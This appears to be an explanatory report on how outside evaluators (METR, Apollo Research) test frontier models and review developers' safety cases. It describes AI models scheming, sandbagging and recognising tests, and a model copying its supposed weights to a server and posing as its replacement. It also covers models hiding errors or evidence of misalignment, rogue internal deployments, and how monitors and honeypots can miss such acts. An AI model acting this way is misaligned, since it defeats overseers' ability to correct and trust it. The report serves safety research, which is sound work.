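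Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figures became public through The Information, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A working week is about 40 hours, so Astra would fail the invented inability test that GPT-5 passed with four doublings to spare. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, sooner than the 16 months in that example, although METR measured the two models on different tasks.

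Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and the researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, in METR's words, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. If a design can be above the bar and still not be useful, the bar is probably low.

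Both kinds of ability matter for the threat METR watches most closely, which is AI taking over AI research. That research requires writing code and deciding which experiments are worth running. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may keep improving faster at coding than at choosing experiments.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

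In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or pose existential risks. He calls the tasks contrived and quotes METR's list of how they differ from real ones: software grades all of them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

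METR agrees with much of the first point. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole piece of work instead of letting software check it. Its two-hour tasks represent what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. In response to criticism of its sample, METR says that its testers are skilled professionals, most of them from leading universities, but this addresses doubts about their ability more than doubts about how many there were.

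*Research acceleration* (2026) uses OpenAI's own records to estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore around two or three hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

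Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same comparison at 80% success. He puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the figures he gets by extrapolating METR's chart. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about current capabilities and how fast they will grow.

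The criticism weakens forecasts more than it weakens inability arguments. If METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length, then a model's horizon on real work is shorter than the published one, and a developer who relies on the published one is being cautious. This is not true for threats that resemble METR's tasks, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker's software can check at once whether the attempt worked.

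Critics also object to the 50% threshold because few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it finds grows at a similar rate. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. On the GPT-5 curve above, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

The success rate that matters for a safety case depends on the threat. If a model can try many times, it might be dangerous at tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. A model trying to escape from a company that would shut it down after one mistake might need a success rate above 80%. A developer should state the success rate that the threat requires and read the horizon off the curve at that point, provided METR has enough tasks there to estimate the curve reliably.

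The measure can still support an inability claim about a model that fails most long software tasks even with good elicitation, as many small open-weight models probably do. For the leading models, a developer would have to argue from the judgement tasks instead, for example that a model which can't design a useful evaluation can't run a research programme without people. That argument rests on a few kinds of task and the opinions of METR's staff. It also lacks a projection like the one METR could make for GPT-5, because trends on such tasks are difficult to establish. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that to continue, according to Newsroom America.

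## METR: reviewing developers' own risk arguments

METR's second kind of evidence is a judgement on whether a developer's own argument about risk is sound. METR reads the developer's risk report, asks for the records behind it, and says publicly which parts it accepts. A time horizon can support only a claim about what a model can do, while a review covers the reasoning that connects all the claims and some facts about training that no test of the finished model could reveal.

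Before it reviewed developers' risk arguments, METR did early work on GPT-4 and Claude that led some people to take it for an auditor. METR clarified publicly that it had not audited either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements prevented METR from telling outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version. By METR's own account, a developer could not have cited that work as meaningful oversight.

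### The first review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report as practice for obligations it might later take on. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 made all nine less likely:

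- It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report on 20 August, including the passages it planned to redact. METR also received a draft internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold.

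METR then asked Anthropic for assurances, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. It sent a checklist of statements, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The checklist included statements that no training had silently reduced a dangerous capability and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

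METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but a company would find it much harder to mislead METR if METR interviewed ten people from different teams in the same way.

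The written questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading the chain of thought, and a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic revised parts of its report. A test of the finished model would probably not have exposed this mistake.

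Other answers were harder to check. For example, Anthropic told METR how it had calculated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not verify the figures.

### Three separate grades

METR grades each major claim on whether the information is adequate, whether the analysis is rigorous, and whether METR agrees with the claim. Information is inadequate if the developer presents its evidence unclearly or leaves out something it could easily have added. The analysis fails if the reasoning does not support the claim. METR can still agree with a badly argued claim because it has other evidence, so readers need all three grades.

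In its review of the pilot report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.1 was low. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic revised the report in response, and the published review lists nine minor and three significant issues.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about deception that needs no planning. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have left traces, because it would have had to work out its strategy in its chain of thought. METR replied that the model might keep quiet about misaligned goals naturally, or because training had taught it to. The model might also have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them, in which case its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

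METR considered all this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable, even if nobody finds a new flaw in the argument.

METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR thought current models could conceivably poison training data at a company with no precautions, though this might be very hard at a company with good ones. The claim that a model is too weak to do it therefore depends on the company's precautions as well as the model's abilities.

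Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR found them reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how Opus 4 differed from its predecessor and from Opus 4.1. METR's agreement that the argument also covers Opus 4.1 therefore relies on details the public cannot see. Anthropic also had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

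### The reviews of 2026

METR (2026) next reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Besides Anthropic's material, METR used its own time-horizon estimate for the model and early results from tests it had not yet released. Its later reviews covered sections of Anthropic's broader risk reports, including those on the risk of AI automating research and development.

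| Review | Anthropic document | Non-public material | Where METR agreed | Where METR disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage risk report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, test data, written answers, one interview | Sabotage risk is low | The model might hide misaligned reasoning or recognise tests without any visible sign |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk report, Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Sabotage risk is low | Evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment tests, and some misaligned behaviour may have gone unnoticed |
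| May 2026 | February 2026 Risk Report, section on automated R&D | Further internal material, some of it from the earlier review | Risk is very low | The evidence in the report does not establish this |
| November 2026 | August 2026 Risk Report, section on automated R&D | Internal data from an 11-week assessment | Catastrophic risk is low | Anthropic may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

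The May review shows why the three grades have to be separate. Anthropic had argued that its models, up to and including Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied instead on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports, since the model's release, that it had automated a key field. A developer who quoted only the agreement would be claiming support for an argument that METR had rejected.

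Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer similar surveys inaccurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The number of respondents matters because, if 15 people answered and all said no, up to 18% of all staff might still say yes, by the calculation used earlier for 60 failed attempts.

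METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research even while people still did part of the work. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher could miss this entirely.

The February report had no redactions for METR to comment on because Anthropic had summarised the non-public evidence or left it out. The report was still not easy to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on that evidence, which included internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

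Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October and a review of the automated R&D section on 5 November.

### Four companies in one report

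In its reviews, METR assesses an argument that a developer has written, but for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it gathered the evidence and wrote the argument itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the report. It examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

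Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

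METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were able to take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

This closely matches the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. A developer can argue that a model lacks the means (an inability argument), the motive (a trustworthiness argument) or the opportunity (a control argument) to cause harm. Only one of these arguments needs to succeed.

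METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, so a company that tried hard to find and stop one could probably have done so. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The remaining reassurance was therefore mostly an inability argument that was weakening as agents improved, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

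The assessment covered companies over a period of time and was not tied to any release. This approach makes sense because agents can do harm inside a company long before customers get the model.

METR openly described the concessions it had made. Companies could withdraw at any point before approving disclosures, and METR would not reveal that they had taken part. They could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relationships with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

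METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing in these terms suggests that it softened the main one. But METR deliberately made it hard to tell the companies apart, so the report is more useful as evidence about the industry than about any one company. A developer could not cite it in a safety case to show that its own monitoring works.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the question it had said the company's February report missed. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of code written and money spent on agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,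 which quotes METR's report at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic arranged this access separately from the employee-like access it granted to evaluators in October.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models using Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's main published figure is that the models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

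Suppose the index used to rise by ten points a year. At the new rate it would rise by 19, almost twice as much. At the low end of the interval it would rise by 15, and at the high end by 28.

The data included three recent models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. They affected the result. As thezvi points out, with public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its usual pace.

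METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is reasonable for this range to be wider than the confidence interval, because the interval cannot account for the chance that the index itself is misleading. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

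### How well the figure holds up

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that nearly every version still gave a figure of about two. The article presents an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord as the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord calculates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast without that jump.

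In the example, that would mean five of the 19 points came from the jump and 14 from steady progress. If the rate has really doubled, the next year should bring another 19 points, but if Ord is right, it should bring 14 unless Anthropic makes another such leap in scale.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact. Both points may be correct, but outsiders still cannot settle the dispute with Ord.

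Anthropic's progress also looks less dramatic when compared with its competitors' progress. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the claim against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

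The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, a doubt critics also raise about time horizons. Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR points out that the models' maths scores have not risen much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Part of the evidence is that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR calls such reports hard to interpret, and they are the same kind of evidence it had criticised in May. If the reports were accurate, something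 else must have been holding the company back, because its models were improving only about twice as fast.

Anthropic had published its own measure of how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads in September. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. The share had been below 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

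The 26% is a share of the work, so it can't show whether research speed doubled. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The work would then take 74% as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). For research to go twice as fast, most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. This is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them. That month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also gave a direct estimate of the speed-up, at least 1.5 times.

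### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, in which METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data that might slow progress over the next year and found no significant ones. METR said its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, which readers cannot see.

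Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The safety reason is somewhat persuasive, since METR's concern was that AI development might accelerate, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead.

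METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and the right to say whether they depended on redacted information. It used both rights and added a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss, according to a German version of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR wrote there that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

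METR's conclusion is more credible than the bare result of a classified government test for two reasons. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own prediction. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic, which had said in August that it did not think it had crossed its own threshold.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic had set the threshold, which serves as an early warning, at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have security that could stop the best-resourced attackers and to monitor everything that happened in its AI development.

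In the August report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated the factor from Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a developer that has to prove it is below a threshold of 2 cannot do so with an estimate only 1.5% under it.

If the total speed-up is a factor of two and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the factor to about 1.8. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could therefore depend on whether the threshold applies to the total speed-up or only to the part caused by AI. In its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was still low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the company seemed to have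 crossed it already.

Anthropic soon agreed. 80,000 Hours reports that in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications, but did not say what it would do about them. McCandlish had promised a separate report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and new steps on safety and security.

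## Apollo Research: testing for deception

METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a deceptive model would leave traces in its written reasoning. Apollo Research tests for deception directly by checking whether a model misleads the people it works for, hides its aims or sandbags (deliberately underperforms).

The tests cover both capability, which is whether a model can scheme at all, and propensity, which is how readily it schemes when it gets the chance. In a safety case, capability matters for an inability argument and propensity for a trustworthiness argument.

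At first Apollo mainly tested capability. In August 2024 it gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 14 tasks on scheming, self-awareness and reasoning about what others believe. GPT-4o answered questions about beliefs well but did poorly when it had to use such reasoning as an agent. Apollo therefore judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's log of its assessments. A month later, Apollo found that OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic abilities for simple scheming. The model sometimes altered data to make its own misaligned action look more aligned.

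### A scenario from 2024

In December 2024 Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a study of six models. In one scenario, the researchers told a model to speed up the spread of renewable energy at all costs, then gave it an ordinary task that involved reading a fictional company's files. One file revealed that the company would soon replace the model with another that had a different goal, and described how to reach the server where the replacement would run. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied dummy files, which it took to be its own weights, to that server, then pretended to be the new model when its developers spoke to it.

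"In-context" means that the model learned of both its goal and the conflict with its developers from the material it was given. The researchers had strongly emphasised the goal and made the means of escape easy to find, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The model may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. These limitations matter for a claim about propensity, but a developer who argues that a model cannot scheme has to account for the result whatever prompted the behaviour.

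Testers can look for sandbagging by asking the same questions under two conditions. Suppose a model gets 95% of a set of arithmetic questions right. The testers then let it find a document saying that developers will remove the mathematical skills of any model that scores above 50%, and its score drops to 45%. The questions haven't changed, so the drop suggests that the model is underperforming on purpose. The method misses a model that hides its ability in both conditions, because its two scores would match.

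### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied whether training could reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says they counted covert actions, meaning cases where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI led most of the training, and Apollo led the evaluations and analysis.

They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report any violations and to refuse and alert a person if it cannot comply. OpenAI hoped that a model that reasons from principles would also behave well in situations not covered in training. To check this, different researchers separately built test situations using different methods, for a total of 26 evaluations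 with more than 180 environments.

| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | About twofold |

The chats cover simpler deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. OpenAI warns that this measure isn't directly comparable with the others, and the company doesn't fully understand why the improvement was so much smaller.

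One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers intervened in the models' chains of thought to find out whether this recognition affected behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added it. The models became more aware of tests after the training against scheming, and ordinary reinforcement learning to improve their abilities had the same effect.

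An invented example shows how this could distort the result. Suppose a model takes covert actions 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. Before training it suspects 40% of the tests, so the measured rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4%. If training only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it suspects 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 2%, even though the model still takes covert actions 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real.

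OpenAI thinks something like this could explain part of the real reduction. Training may remove scheming or teach a model to hide it better, and the model's behavior looks the same in both cases.

### From test results to a safety claim

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, considered what claims such tests could support. Most of them worked at Apollo. They break the risk into three factors:

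P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the outcome, if it schemes)

If the factors were 50%, 10% and 2%, for example, the risk would be 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues think any real estimates would very likely be badly calibrated, so they use the formula to organise the reasoning. A developer can argue that any one of the factors is low.

A developer who argues that the model will not scheme may test it with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, such as an apparent chance to copy its weights to an outside server.

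| Route | Evidence it needs | Assumptions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheming inability:** the model cannot scheme | It fails tests of scheming reasoning, with good elicitation and no sandbagging | The tests measure the right ability, and a model that lacks it cannot cause this kind of harm |
| **Harm inability:** the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it schemes | It fails tests of sabotage, hacking and self-replication, again without sandbagging | The tests cover every way of causing the harm, and elicitation came close to the model's best |
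| **Alignment via evaluation:** tests would catch scheming before release | It ignores the honeypots, and monitoring finds no sign that it is faking good behaviour | The honeypots are varied enough, and the monitoring is highly accurate |
| **Alignment via training:** the training is unlikely to produce a schemer | The training lacks features that produced signs of scheming in earlier experiments | Researchers have checked most of the features that matter, and no signs means a low probability |

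Balesni and colleagues also propose harm control, which is a control argument applied to a scheming model.

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model was unable to scheme, and Barrett and colleagues disputed the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. Balesni and colleagues had noted a related gap. Someone could fine-tune a model to insert security flaws into code, and the model might do so even if it could not come up with the plan itself.

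Both inability routes also require evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. The simplest evidence is that it cannot plan a deception, but this is circular when the test is meant to measure that ability. Fine-tuning the model on good solutions is an alternative, but it has the limits that Clymer and colleagues described, and it fails if the solutions came from a model that was already sandbagging.

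In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought no safety case could rest mainly on the two alignment routes, although those routes could support a case built on inability or control. A scheming model might ignore a honeypot because it suspects a test, or because it believes the opportunity is real but not worth the risk of getting caught. It might also act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 honeypots would have less than a 10% chance of catching it, but a million similar opportunities during deployment would lead to about 100 attempts.

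### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognised every test could behave well in all of them whether or not it was aligned, so its clean record would not be evidence of alignment. Most models probably recognise only some tests. According to Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated set of alignment tests. That figure counts only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rate of recognition may be higher.

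Apollo's log shows how its conclusions have changed as models improved:

| Date | Model | What Apollo reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (early checkpoint) | More strategic deception than any frontier model it had studied before |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Deceives in some scenarios and regularly reasons about the purpose of tests |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (checkpoint) | Evidence of sandbagging and of strong evaluation awareness |
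| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tasks in sabotaging AI research, better than people |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |

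According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no assessment, and Anthropic could not cite Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A month later, METR raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's own alignment tests.

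Evaluation awareness undermines a bad result less than a good one. Apollo found sandbagging in the Sonnet 4.5 checkpoint even though the model often recognised tests, and a developer cannot dismiss that finding because the model may have known it was being tested. Apollo's tests can therefore weaken a safety case more easily than they can support it.

Apollo's conclusions also now offer less support for a safety case. Until late 2025, Apollo could say that an OpenAI model was probably unable to cause a catastrophe by scheming. In its statements on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it only compares them with earlier models. A comparison helps a safety case only if somebody has shown that the earlier model was safe, and small increases in risk add up. If five successive models were each 20% riskier than the one before, an increase that testers might not call substantial, the fifth would be about two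 and a half times as risky as the model that preceded the first.

### Three remedies

More realistic tests are the most direct remedy. UK AISI has built simulations of AI companies in which a model helps with safety research and has chances to sabotage it. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* says that it has expanded these tests since sharing early results in November 2025 and works with Anthropic on them. But more capable models may notice smaller flaws in a simulation. The models in AISI's July 2026 incident also treated real targets as simulated, so realism doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a situation as real.

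Testers can also read the chain of thought for signs that a model suspects a test or intends to deceive. The 2025 study depended on this, and OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for the duration of the project. Without that access, Apollo would have seen only what the models did and had to guess whether an omission was deliberate.

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming, which a reader can easily spot, from obfuscated scheming, in which the text looks innocent or contains a code, and hidden scheming, which does not appear in the text. OpenAI therefore asks developers not to put training pressure on the chain of thought. METR's questions had brought to light a possible case of such pressure at Anthropic. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning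 is harder to monitor, so this method seems to be getting less effective.

If the text becomes uninformative, researchers could examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They might train a probe, a small program that detects when those numbers represent an intention to fake good behaviour. To validate the probe, they would need models known to scheme, probably ones they had deliberately made to scheme. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that most such methods had not been validated. Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, is to work inside OpenAI under a November 2026 agreement, but thezvi notes that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. No published result yet lets a developer cite internal states as strong evidence that a model isn't scheming.

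### The four claims at OpenAI

All three remedies help evaluators who test finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch harm that occurs inside the company before release, and that the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models.

Apollo therefore wants to check a developer's claims about the whole process. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) it narrows the subject to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The post sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make. In November 2026 Apollo agreed to assess all four at OpenAI in a four-month pilot, although OpenAI may redact some of the evidence from its reports:

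- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not elicit it;
- it has not occurred in internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

**Training.** An episode in which a model disabled a monitor and earned a higher reward for it would refute the first claim. Apollo can look for such episodes because OpenAI is to supply reinforcement learning records, including rewards and the available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Finding none would be weaker evidence. If Apollo read 3,000 episodes at random and found no rewarded subversion, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 0.1%, or as many as 10,000 cases in a run of ten million episodes. Apollo would therefore have to search where subversion is most likely, such as in tasks where the model could edit its own tests.

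Some earlier findings count against this claim. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI found that models increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. Seeking a grader's approval gives a model a reason to hide mistakes, though it isn't subversion. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its later versions to hide errors from users.

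Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much training Apollo can examine. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. Finding no deception in one part of training could not support a claim about the rest.

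Apollo's original version of the second claim was that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version, which thezvi quotes, is only that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognised every test could satisfy OpenAI's version and fail Apollo's. The best support would be a model that behaves well in varied, realistic honeypots and still does so when researchers remove any reasoning about being tested. One clear attempt at subversion would refute either version.

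**Internal use.** For the third claim, Apollo needs to know how much of OpenAI's internal use the monitors cover and how often they catch an attempt. Suppose they cover 90% of use and catch 80% of the attempts they see, so that they catch 72% of all attempts. They would miss a single attempt 28% of the time, but they would miss all of five independent attempts only about 0.2% of the time. A record with no alerts would therefore be good evidence against frequent subversion but poor evidence against a rare attempt. Apollo could measure the catch rate by planting attempts.

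OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have evidence of misalignment concealed, and these may be counterexamples to the claim. That depends on which models and dates the claim covers, and on whether Apollo counts concealment as an attack on the company's controls.

**Detectability.** To test the fourth claim, researchers could train a model in a safe setting to subvert its controls and see whether OpenAI's monitors notice the reasoning behind the subversion. They could also measure how well a model plans a deception without writing out its reasoning. If it plans well, its written reasoning may not reveal an attempt. A successful subversion with innocent-looking reasoning would refute the claim for that model. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra makes the claim harder to support for the company's newest models. If the claim fails, the evidence for the other three also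 weakens, because Apollo would have trouble telling deliberate subversion from an honest mistake in the training records, tests and logs of internal use.

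## What evaluators are allowed to see

Apollo can assess its four claims at OpenAI only if the company lets it read training records and internal logs. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Only a few got early or privileged access, at the developer's discretion.

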